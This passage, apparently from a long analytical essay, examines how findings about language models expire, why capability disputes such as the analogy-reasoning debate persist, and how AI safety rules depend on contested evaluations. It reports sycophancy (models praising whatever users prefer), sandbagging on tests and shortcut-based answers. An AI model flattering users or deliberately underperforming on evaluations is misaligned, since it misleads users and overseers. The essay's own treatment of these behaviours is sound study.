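Publication after peer review doesn't end a dispute either. The paper on sudden abilities passed review about eight months before Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo posted their objection.

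These five cases are unrepresentative of disputes in general. They probably make critics look faster than usual, because a famous paper attracts objections at once, while a mistake in an obscure one may go unnoticed for years or forever. A list like this one also tends to leave out arguments that faded away, because cases with a clear ending are easier to date.

### Claims that people can check outright

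Some claims about AI are settled within days because other people can check them directly. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They had relied on a website that lists his problems, but Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs it, explained that it marked a problem as open when he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published, and the OpenAI staff withdrew the claim within days.

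An earlier paper with the same solution is enough to refute a claim of novelty, and anyone with the training can read it, so nobody had to argue about prompts, scoring or what counts as reasoning. The refutation did not affect a smaller claim, that GPT-5 could find published solutions that an expert on these problems had missed.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

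Reviewers didn't need to read all 17 million lines, which they could not have done in a day. Once the program accepts a proof, people only have to make three checks, which are short compared with the proof: that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, and that the checking program works.

The certificate settles whether the theorem is true, but not how much of the work Claude could have done alone. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A claim that Claude can prove famous conjectures without an expert's help would need other evidence, such as unguided attempts on other problems.

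People could also check part of the dispute over Apple's puzzles outright. Six pairs can't cross a river in a boat that holds three, whichever model attempts the puzzle. Claude also failed with three pairs, but explaining that failure requires studying Claude itself, which takes more than a short calculation.

### Fifty findings tested again

Whether a finding still holds is easier to measure than whether researchers agree about it. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 newer models to retest 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs). Eight developers released the 20 models, both small and large, between July 2024 and September 2026. James Zou had also co-written the 2023 paper that reported GPT-4 getting worse.

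For each finding, Queen and Zou measured the effect in every model and fitted a trend line against the models' release dates. They then compared the height of the line on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper:

e = effect on the trend line / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was, and an e of 0 means it has gone. A finding counted as expired if e was 0.2 or less.

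| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, missing facts in the middle of a long text, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Failing questions that require two linked facts, preferring longer answers when judging, inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
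| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favoring their own output when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and found that 55 percent of the works it cited did not exist. Under the definition, this finding would count as expired once the trend line fell to 11 percent, a fifth of the original rate. Queen and Zou report that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 now rarely invent a citation. But the finding would also count as expired if a model still invented one citation in ten, and that model's users would still have to check every reference.

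The trend line also averages over very different models, and Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some of them. Someone who uses a small, cheap model can't assume that a flaw is gone just because the line is close to zero.

### How long the findings lasted

Queen and Zou report that most of the findings had expired or clearly weakened within 15 months of publication. According to Губайловский's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, the findings that expired lasted about 16 months on average. The shortest-lived finding, that models reason too long about simple arithmetic, lasted about six weeks. The finding that models tend to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. Two years after publication, about 60 percent of the effects were still visible in new models.

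The average of 16 months understates how long findings last, because it covers only those that have ended. If the other 28 findings have each lasted two years so far, the average for all 50 would already be more than 20 months, and it would keep rising until the last one ended.

Turner (2026) misstated these figures in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post from the day after the study came out. According to the post's subtitle, most claims about LLMs "don't hold up a few months after publication". But Queen and Zou found that fewer than half of the findings had expired, and that those that did lasted well over a year on average.

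### Which kinds of finding last

Most of the expired findings are failures at tasks with a right answer, such as counting letters or doing arithmetic in an unusual number base. Developers can measure these failures automatically and train models to avoid them. A model's preferences are harder to train away because there is often no reference answer to compare them with, and training can even reinforce them. Губайловский recalls that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it praised all their ideas. The company admitted it had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions.

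A finding's subject is a poor guide to how long it will stay true. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had stopped being true, as had six of the eleven about flattery and deception, almost the same proportion. Models mostly stopped giving up correct answers when a user challenged them, but became more likely to praise what the user preferred. Researchers would call both behaviors sycophancy, but only the first involves a question with a correct answer.

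Queen and Zou also point out that three of the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers persisted or got stronger. That is weak evidence that such findings last longer, since eight of the other 40 did too. At that rate, two of the ten would have lasted, one fewer than did.

### What the choice of findings limits

Queen and Zou chose 50 widely cited findings, which could bias the share of expired findings in either direction. Developers know about famous flaws and have a reason to fix them, so these may expire sooner than obscure flaws. But widely cited findings may also last longer, if people go on citing a finding because it keeps turning out to be true. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the true share of expired findings could plausibly lie between 30 and 58 percent.

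The examples are also mostly flaws and biases, which better models are likely to lose. A finding that a model can do something usually holds for its successors too, so the 44 percent is a poor estimate of how many positive findings stop being true.

Repeating the original test can also mislead, because some of the prompts had been public for years and newer models may have trained on them or on discussions of the answers. A model trained on many posts about the letters in "strawberry" may count them correctly and still miscount the letters in a less famous word. Testing each flaw with new examples as well would show whether the flaw was gone or only its best-known case had been fixed.

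A finding that was wrong from the start would look the same as one that was once true but has expired. If a striking result came from chance or a scoring error, newer models won't show the effect, and neither would the old ones. To show that the finding was once true, researchers have to replicate it on the original model, or at least on one from the same period.

### How old the tested models are

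Findings can also be out of date by the time they are published. Four studies from 2026 each used a different method to measure how far research papers lag behind the models.

In "Frontier Lag", Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag behind the best model of the day by capability rather than by time. They used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150 points.

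*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) counted the days from the release of the newest model in a paper to the paper's appearance online. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured a similar delay, in quarters of a year, for papers in PubMed, a database of medical research. It could use only papers that named a model in the title or abstract. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined in detail 40 papers and reports, chosen by hand to cover a wide range of topics.

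| Study | Papers measured | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 | Points behind the best available model | Median of 10.45, growing by about 4 points a year |
| Gabashvili | 1,845 | Days since the newest tested model's release | Median of 474 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 | Quarters since the newest named model's release | Mean rose from 1.33 in early 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026 |
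| Iacono | 40 | Days since the newest tested model's release | Median of 281 |

A paper can be up to date by one measure, time or capability, and out of date by the other. A team that tested GPT-4o mini on its release day would have a lag of zero days, even though the more capable GPT-4o was already available. A team that tested the best model in the world and then waited a year for a journal to publish the results would have no capability gap by Gringras and Salahshoor's measure, because they compare models on the date of the test. Only 18.4 percent of the papers they could read in full gave that date.

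The mix of publications matters too, because preprints come out sooner than journal articles. Journal articles made up 88 percent of Gabashvili's collection and about 63 percent of Iacono's. In Gabashvili's data, the median model age was 218 days for preprints and 504.5 days for journal articles. Iacono's figures are lower for both, at 56 and 395 days, which may only reflect which papers Iacono picked.

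Two of the studies found similar lags. In mid-2026 the mean lag in the medical papers was 6.08 quarters, or about 555 days, and Gabashvili's median for 2026 is 531 days. Many of the papers in Gabashvili's collection are also about health, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence about fields such as coding.

"The Illusion of Thinking" was published quickly by these standards. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in Apple's main comparisons, on 24 February 2025. The model was 103 days old when the preprint came out and 269 days old when the conference version did. The median for conference papers in Gabashvili's data is 509 days. Even so, Anthropic had already released Claude 4 about two weeks before the preprint.

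### Where the delay comes from

Peer review accounts for less of the delay than the time before submission. Gabashvili found submission dates for about a third of the journal articles. At the median, the newest model tested was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. In 494 articles, the tested model had a successor by the time of publication, and in 398 of those it already had one at submission.

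Turner recommends posting a preprint before review, or perhaps skipping review when results will soon be out of date. One of his own examples shows that this might achieve little. A paper published in *PLOS One* in April 2026 reported that doctoral students beat generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The test used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The model was about 19 months old when the journal received the paper in December 2025, and publication followed only about four months later.

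The time before submission includes the study, the writing, any earlier rejections, and any delay in starting if the model was already old when the study began. Gabashvili's data can't separate these. After adjustment for other differences, papers that relied on human graders did not have clearly older models at submission than papers with automatic scoring, but Gabashvili could classify only 40 percent of the papers by scoring method.

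Researchers do switch to newer models, but not fast enough to keep the lag from growing. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if medical researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026 instead of 6.08. By their estimate, switching offset 56 percent of the drift.

Randomized trials, which assign people by chance to use a model or not, are often the most careful medical studies, but they also test some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. About 62 percent of the trials studied a model family that its developer had stopped updating.

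Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the models researchers choose rather than the length of trials. They point out that trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study. But this comparison can't separate the two explanations. A team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 chose a current model, but if the trial took two years, the model was discontinued by the time it ended. Slow trials would therefore tend to drop out of the comparison, which included only 22 trials. Their suggestion to design trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model makes sense under either explanation.

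### When an old model doesn't make a finding old

None of the four studies measured whether the findings were wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," and Gabashvili warns that a model's successor may be no better at the task in question.

Iacono separates the age of a model from what he calls claim currency, meaning how well a conclusion still holds after models and products have changed. If the test was sound, it will always be true that "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%," but the broader claim that "large language models achieve 68%" may be false by the time it is read. Iacono expects rankings and claims about what AI can't do to go out of date quickly, and findings about trust or learning to last longer. The audit of 40 papers did not test this proposal, though the proposal fits the contrast between failures and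 preferences that Queen and Zou found.

An Oxford University study found that people often got wrong health advice from AI. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) uses it as an example of research that new models have overtaken, because it tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. But Axios also reports that the wrong advice was mostly due to how users asked their questions. A newer model might or might not handle badly worded questions better, and we couldn't tell from its score on a medical exam, because exam questions are well worded.

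### Outliving a dispute without settling it

When a new model passes a test that an old one failed, both sides of a dispute tend to feel vindicated, though the success alone supports neither. Critics of the test take the success as proof that AI had the ability all along, while its defenders reply that the test measured a real ability that models have since acquired.

When a new model passes a test that an old model failed, its success may not show why the old model failed. The test may have been sound and the old model may have lacked an ability that the new one has. Or the test may have been unsound, and the old model failed because it stopped partway through long answers, which the new one doesn't do. If the new model would pass nine times out of ten under either explanation, its success doesn't change the odds between them.

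If a new model solves a puzzle without cheating under the original conditions, then the puzzle was solvable and the answer fit within the limit. But that success doesn't explain why an earlier model failed on a puzzle that everyone already knew was solvable.

To find out why the old model failed, researchers have to test that model again, as the MIT paper *Lost in Context* did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. Ideally they change one condition at a time. The Madrid team changed both the model and the prompt, so its success with three pairs can't show why Claude failed.

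The same reasoning applies to claims that overstate what AI can do. A false report of what a model has done does not become true because later models are more capable. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis does not make it true that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems a year earlier. Even if a current model could pass every exam in MIT's mathematics degree, GPT-4's reported perfect score in 2023 would still be unsupported.

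For many purposes it doesn't matter why an old model failed. A company choosing a model in December 2026 needs to know what current models can do, and an unexplained failure by Claude 3.7 Sonnet won't affect its choice. Researchers also have limited time, and an outdated finding about one model's arithmetic may not deserve more of it.

The explanation matters more when people want to predict how a model will do on another task, or to design a better test. If the models Apple tested failed because errors build up over long answers, we should expect newer models to fail when answers get even longer, and checking each step should help. If they failed because they gave up too early, training can remove the habit. Either explanation fits newer models solving eight disks, but the two suggest different tests for a task with a million steps.

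Faults in a test can also remain after newer models replace the ones that exposed them. The broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro would have stayed broken even if models had scored higher.

Companies eventually switch off their old models, and researchers may then lose the chance to settle a dispute by experiment. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns developers that "Requests to retired models fail." Some other companies that host Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates, which can give researchers a little longer. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) has a category for papers published after the model they tested had been retired, which meant no reader could have repeated the test through the developer.

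When a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so researchers will be able to repeat Apple's experiments on it years from now. For closed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, they will have to rely on whatever outputs somebody saved once their developers stop offering them.

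## Why do some disputes stay open?

Researchers sometimes agree on the scores in an experiment and still disagree about what the model can do. They have argued since 2022 over whether language models can reason by analogy, for example, although each side has largely reproduced the other's results. Testing a newer model can't settle a dispute like that, because the two sides would also disagree about what its score meant.

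### Does reasoning by analogy include counting?

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy problem. One kind uses strings of letters. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". Another uses grids of digits with one digit missing, modeled on a well-known intelligence test. GPT-3 matched or beat the students in most settings without any training on the tasks, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems.

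Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar letter problems in its training data. They wrote new ones that used a shuffled alphabet and changes that skip a letter. Their alphabet begins x y l k w b, so "x y l k" might change to "x y l b", because b comes two places after k. GPT-3 scored below 10 percent on four of the six kinds of problem, while 121 students at the University of Washington did well on all of them. The idea of altering familiar tasks this way comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which tested models on tasks such as arithmetic in base 9. The models did worse on the altered tasks but mostly stayed above chance.

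In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied how many letters of the alphabet they shuffled, and in some problems replaced the letters with symbols. People solved 75 percent of the analogy problems, GPT-3 solved 49 percent and GPT-4 solved 45 percent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar.

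Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in the list, which they said language models do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people. Their error counts imply that it solved 67 percent of the problems with adjacent letters and 50 percent of those that skip a letter. On one type of problem it got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the gap between letters.

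This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rules, but the two versions differed in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. A test with written reasoning and no code would have separated the two effects.

Lewis and Mitchell also rejected the premise that a solver needs to know each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet. They argued that a solver only needs to know which letter comes next, which GPT-4 could almost always name when asked directly. They also pointed out that the inventors of letter-string problems, including Mitchell, had meant to keep arithmetic out of them.

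In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) also altered the digit grids and the story problems. In the story problems, the solver chooses which of two stories is more like a third story.

| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit grid, missing digit at the bottom right | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit grid, missing digit in a random place | 77.1% | 47.7% |
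| Grid with symbols in place of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against Webb's explanation, because moving the missing digit doesn't require counting along an alphabet, and GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a sample grid. But GPT-4 did better than people when symbols replaced the digits, so it was not relying on familiar digits either. Its ability carried over to some unfamiliar problems but not to others.

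More data could settle part of this dispute. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to five newer models. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2 percent of those with adjacent letters and 97.3 percent of those that skip a letter. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 58.7 and 29.5 percent. In Webb's 2024 experiment, people solved 51.5 percent of the problems that skip a letter. At least one current model can do what GPT-3 could not, although the problems have been public for years and may be in its training data. Researchers could easily check whether that explains its score by testing it on a newly shuffled alphabet.

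Researchers can't use a test score to settle whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy. Webb and colleagues regard analogy as one mental process among several, so they learn little about it from a model's failure at counting. Lewis and Mitchell take reasoning by analogy to mean applying a rule to unfamiliar material, and in their view a model that can't do that lacks the general ability, whatever the cause. Long and colleagues avoid the question by warning that a high score on these problems is not evidence of general reasoning.

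Researchers even have to choose which answers count as correct. Someone who answers "i j k e" to the first example may have followed the rule "replace the last letter with e", which also fits. Lewis and Mitchell found that 39 percent of people's wrong answers followed an alternative rule of this kind, compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's and 6 percent of GPT-3's. They still used Webb's definition of a correct answer, which avoided a dispute over scoring.

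### Right answers by unintended routes

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described research from the Santa Fe Institute, where Mitchell works, as showing that reasoning models can do very well on a reasoning benchmark by using superficial shortcuts. It compared this to gaming the system, but the research results are more mixed than the article suggests.

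In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a number for each color. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 percent of the puzzles in that form, slightly more than the 73 percent that people solved from pictures.

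The team also asked the models to state the rule in words and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their color, and removing the first two. That rule fits the examples, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, where the solver should pick the middle color, Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer from a rule about how often each number appeared.

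About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. That is a minority, but a much larger share than the roughly 7 percent for people.

The gap between o3 and people is also less certain than those figures suggest. The team couldn't classify the rules behind another 19 percent of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended too, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26 percent. People also saw pictures, and might have relied on number patterns if they had seen numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had credited models with humanlike abstraction based on the same text format, and that they are disputing that inference.

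A model may also solve a puzzle one way and describe a different way. In over 90 percent of the cases the team checked, the answer matched the rule the model stated, but it could also match a rule that the model made up afterwards.

Accuracy overstated these models' abilities when they received text but understated them when they received pictures. On pictures, o3 with tools produced the right grid for 29.2 percent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 percent. Gemini produced the right grid for only 5.8 percent and stated the intended rule for 23.5 percent.

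Testing the same rule on more grids can reveal shortcuts without relying on a model's own description. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. This gap may reflect shortcuts, since a shortcut that works on one grid will often fail on another, but slips would have a similar effect. A model that used the right rule for every puzzle but had a one-in-ten chance of getting each grid wrong would solve all ten grids in only 35 percent of the puzzles.

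Mondorf and colleagues, who include two members of the Santa Fe team, also looked inside the models and found that puzzles with the same kind of operation, such as moving or recoloring objects, produced similar internal activity even when the rules and grids differed. They take this as a sign that the models form stable abstractions, but they have not shown that the models use these patterns when they answer. They propose a much stronger test, which is to alter the internal activity and see whether the answer changes.

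### Judging a test by its result

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, described a circular problem he called the experimenter's regress. His best-known example is the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminum cylinders, but other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, they had to know whose detector worked. A working detector registers the waves if they are there, but the physicists disagreed about whether they were there. People could therefore judge a detector by whether it gave the result they expected.

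AI researchers rarely have this trouble with test scores. Repeating a test on a language model is cheap compared with building a gravitational-wave detector, and Lewis and Mitchell got GPT-3 results close to Webb's when they repeated the original letter problems. The regress better describes disputes over whether a test measures the right ability. GPT-4's failures with shuffled alphabets could mean that the new problems were unfair or that its earlier success was misleading. Someone who already believes that GPT-4 can reason by analogy will find the first explanation more natural, and running the same problems again won't show which explanation is right.

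Physicists can check a detector by feeding it a pulse of known strength. The closest equivalent for an AI test is to give it to people, who presumably have the ability it tests. Hodel and West gave the altered problems to their students to confirm that the problems were fair, but warned against treating the comparison with people as direct evidence about GPT-3. Researchers can also find some faults in a test, such as Apple's impossible river crossings, without looking at its results.

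Using the distinction between competence and performance loosely can prolong the regress. An optimist can blame any failure on something other than the missing ability, and a skeptic can attribute any success to memory or a shortcut. Both are sometimes right, so their explanations need to predict something new. Webb's explanation predicted that GPT-4 would do better with help in counting, and it did. The explanation also suggests that GPT-4 should cope with altered problems that require no counting, but it didn't cope with the grids with a moved gap, which require none. Likewise, the shortcut explanation predicts that a model should fail where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

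### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Webb's original claim was about one version of GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before Lewis and Mitchell had finished their tests. They couldn't try it on the altered grids or stories, so they used later models. GPT-4 had trouble when the gap was moved, so GPT-3 probably would have too, but nobody can test that now.

Even when a model is still available, its settings may be hard to reproduce. Beger and colleagues ran o3 at low and medium "reasoning effort", but OpenAI doesn't say how many tokens those settings allow. The setting can affect results. In Long and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3 percent of the adjacent-letter problems at low effort and 99.2 percent at high effort.

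Companies also withhold information that could settle a dispute. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's earlier results on AI reasoning were "wrong", and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. Outsiders can test the newer models, but they can't check his explanation without knowing how the old ones were trained. If he is right about the quirk, calling the results "wrong" also seems inaccurate, because the older models did fail.

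Sometimes the people in an experiment change as well as the models. In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The experiment required developers to do some tasks, chosen at random, without AI. When METR tried to repeat the study, some developers were unwilling to do that.

This biases the result as well as shrinking the sample. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI saves 40 percent of the time on half of them and none on the rest. The true saving is 20 percent. If the developer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps from the study, the saving on the remaining tasks is only about 13 percent. A repeat study could therefore make AI look less useful because developers had come to depend on it, and paying more people to take part would not remove the bias.

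### From toy puzzles to fundamental limits

In his critique of Apple's puzzle study, Lawrence Chan also objected to a whole style of argument, in which skeptics concede that neural networks do impressive things, show that the networks fail in some simple artificial setting, and conclude that the impressive things are an illusion. His earliest example is a book from the late 1960s by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who proved that a single-layer network cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The proof was correct, but networks with more layers can do it.

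Chan thinks a claim about fundamental limits should rest on a broad empirical trend or an applicable mathematical result, not just a few toy examples. In Chan's view, anyone making such a claim should also explain why the limit matters for what people value in language models, such as writing software, and why they expect it to survive researchers' efforts to remove it. Chan doesn't think Apple's study meets these standards.

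The best defense of toy puzzles is that we know exactly what a general method would do on them. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said that Apple had found the maximum number of steps the models could follow from their training. Newer models can follow more steps, he said, but most of the time they probably haven't learned the algorithm.

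Impressive results on other tasks don't refute the claim that models have a fundamental limit. Kambhampati and Mitchell both pointed out that ordinary software often guides a model and checks its output, so a success may be partly due to the software. But models have also solved hard problems without such help. And if each new model gets further than the last, the limit looks less and less fundamental.

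Chan also reported an informal observation and considered it the best case for Apple's paper. Models seemed to do much better at getting three pairs across the river when the prompt called them missionaries and cannibals, or jealous husbands, instead of actors and agents. The puzzle is the same under any name, so the models may have been partly recalling solutions to the famous versions. Anyone could test this properly by changing only the names in the prompt.

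How much a failure on a toy problem proves depends on the claim being tested. A few such failures are enough to refute the claim that a model has a general ability, but they do little to show that the model lacks the ability altogether. GPT-3's failures on Hodel and West's shuffled-alphabet problems were therefore good evidence against Webb's broad claim about the model, but would have been poor evidence that it couldn't reason by analogy at all.

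### The appeal of a strong title

Some disputes stay open because a paper's title makes a broader claim than its experiment supports. A strong title attracts readers, citations and press coverage, but opponents can keep attacking the broader claim after everyone has accepted the results. Few people would have argued for a year about a paper with a narrower title, such as "Early 2025 Models Make Mistakes in Long Puzzle Solutions".

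AI companies also have money at stake. Kambhampati complained to Quanta Magazine that people claim abilities early because they might eventually become real, and said, "That's not science. That is investment." Bubeck thought it more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Critics benefit from attention too. Researchers get little credit for publishing corrections, so neither side gains much by narrowing a claim later.

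Some researchers do change a paper's title to better match what they tested. The University of Amsterdam lists the journal version of the larger analogy study as Lewis and Mitchell (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. The earlier title had "Large Language Models" in place of "GPT Models", although the study tested only OpenAI's models. The Santa Fe team also changed its title, which was originally a question about whether AI models reason abstractly as humans do. The new title is about the difference between performance and competence, which is closer to what the team measured.

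### Predictions and joint experiments

A result is harder to explain away when opponents have said beforehand what they expect. Hodel and West came close to this. They showed Taylor Webb their altered problems before testing any people, and Webb expected people to find them much harder too. The students they tested did well, and Hodel and West declared the prediction refuted.

But when Webb and colleagues later ran their own test, people found problems that skipped a letter much harder and solved only about half of them. Hodel and West had first shown their participants an example with the shuffled alphabet, while Webb's participants saw only an example with ordinary letters. That may explain the different results, or the students may have been better at such puzzles. If the two sides had agreed on the instructions and on what score would count as "much harder", one experiment might have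 been enough.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman urged opponents to run studies together, which he called adversarial collaboration. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed the data together in 2023, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. They agreed that happiness levels off only for roughly the least happy fifth of people and keeps rising with income for the rest.

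Joint experiments can leave a dispute open. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on predictions for independent laboratories to test. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory, and the argument continued.

Neither side in the analogy dispute appears to have proposed a joint experiment, though one would be inexpensive to run. They could give one model the same new problems with and without code, let it write out its reasoning both times, and test people with the same instructions. They would first have to agree on whether a model that succeeds only with code has passed.

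## What should policy do when it rests on a contested capability claim?

Governments and companies often have to decide on safeguards before researchers agree about what a model can do. If the possible harm is much greater than the burden of a safeguard, the safeguard can be worth having even when the claim behind it is probably wrong. If the harm and the burden are closer in size, it matters more who is right and who has to produce the evidence.

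### Rules that depend on capability findings

Four sets of rules show how differently policymakers have handled this.

| Rules | Who produces the evidence | Elicitation required | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | State of the art, and at least what a realistic attacker could manage | The European Commission can run its own evaluation, and courts can review its decisions |
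| California's SB 53 | The developer | No set standard, but large developers must publish their approach | The attorney general can sue over false or misleading statements, but not over reasonable mistakes made in good faith |
| Companies' own safety policies | The developer | Whatever the policy promises | The company's leaders decide |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The developer, with a check by an auditor it hires | No set standard | A committee of the company's board oversees the response |

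The EU's AI Act partly puts the burden of proof on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to guard against weak elicitation and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

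California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also summarize their assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't count information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. A developer therefore needs to know what its model adds to an internet search, which is harder to measure than the model's knowledge.

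Companies' own policies tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Testers had to try about as hard as a realistic attacker would and use versions of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. But the company's own executives made that judgment, and a company can rewrite its policy.

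Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have independent board members oversee the results. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

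Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is different from finding out what a model can do. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its biological tests as planned and reported the results to the right people, without asking whether better prompts would have changed those results. Such an audit would miss many of the faults described in earlier sections, such as impossible questions and bad scoring.

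Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is real. If an evaluator reports a serious weakness and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the review, she thinks the evaluator must be free to stand by the evidence. But her solution leaves the developer to make the final decision on whether to test further, fix the problem or restrict the release.

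In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline and release several models before an auditor reported on any of them.

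### Do models help novices make biological weapons?

All four sets of rules cover the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers study this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without one.

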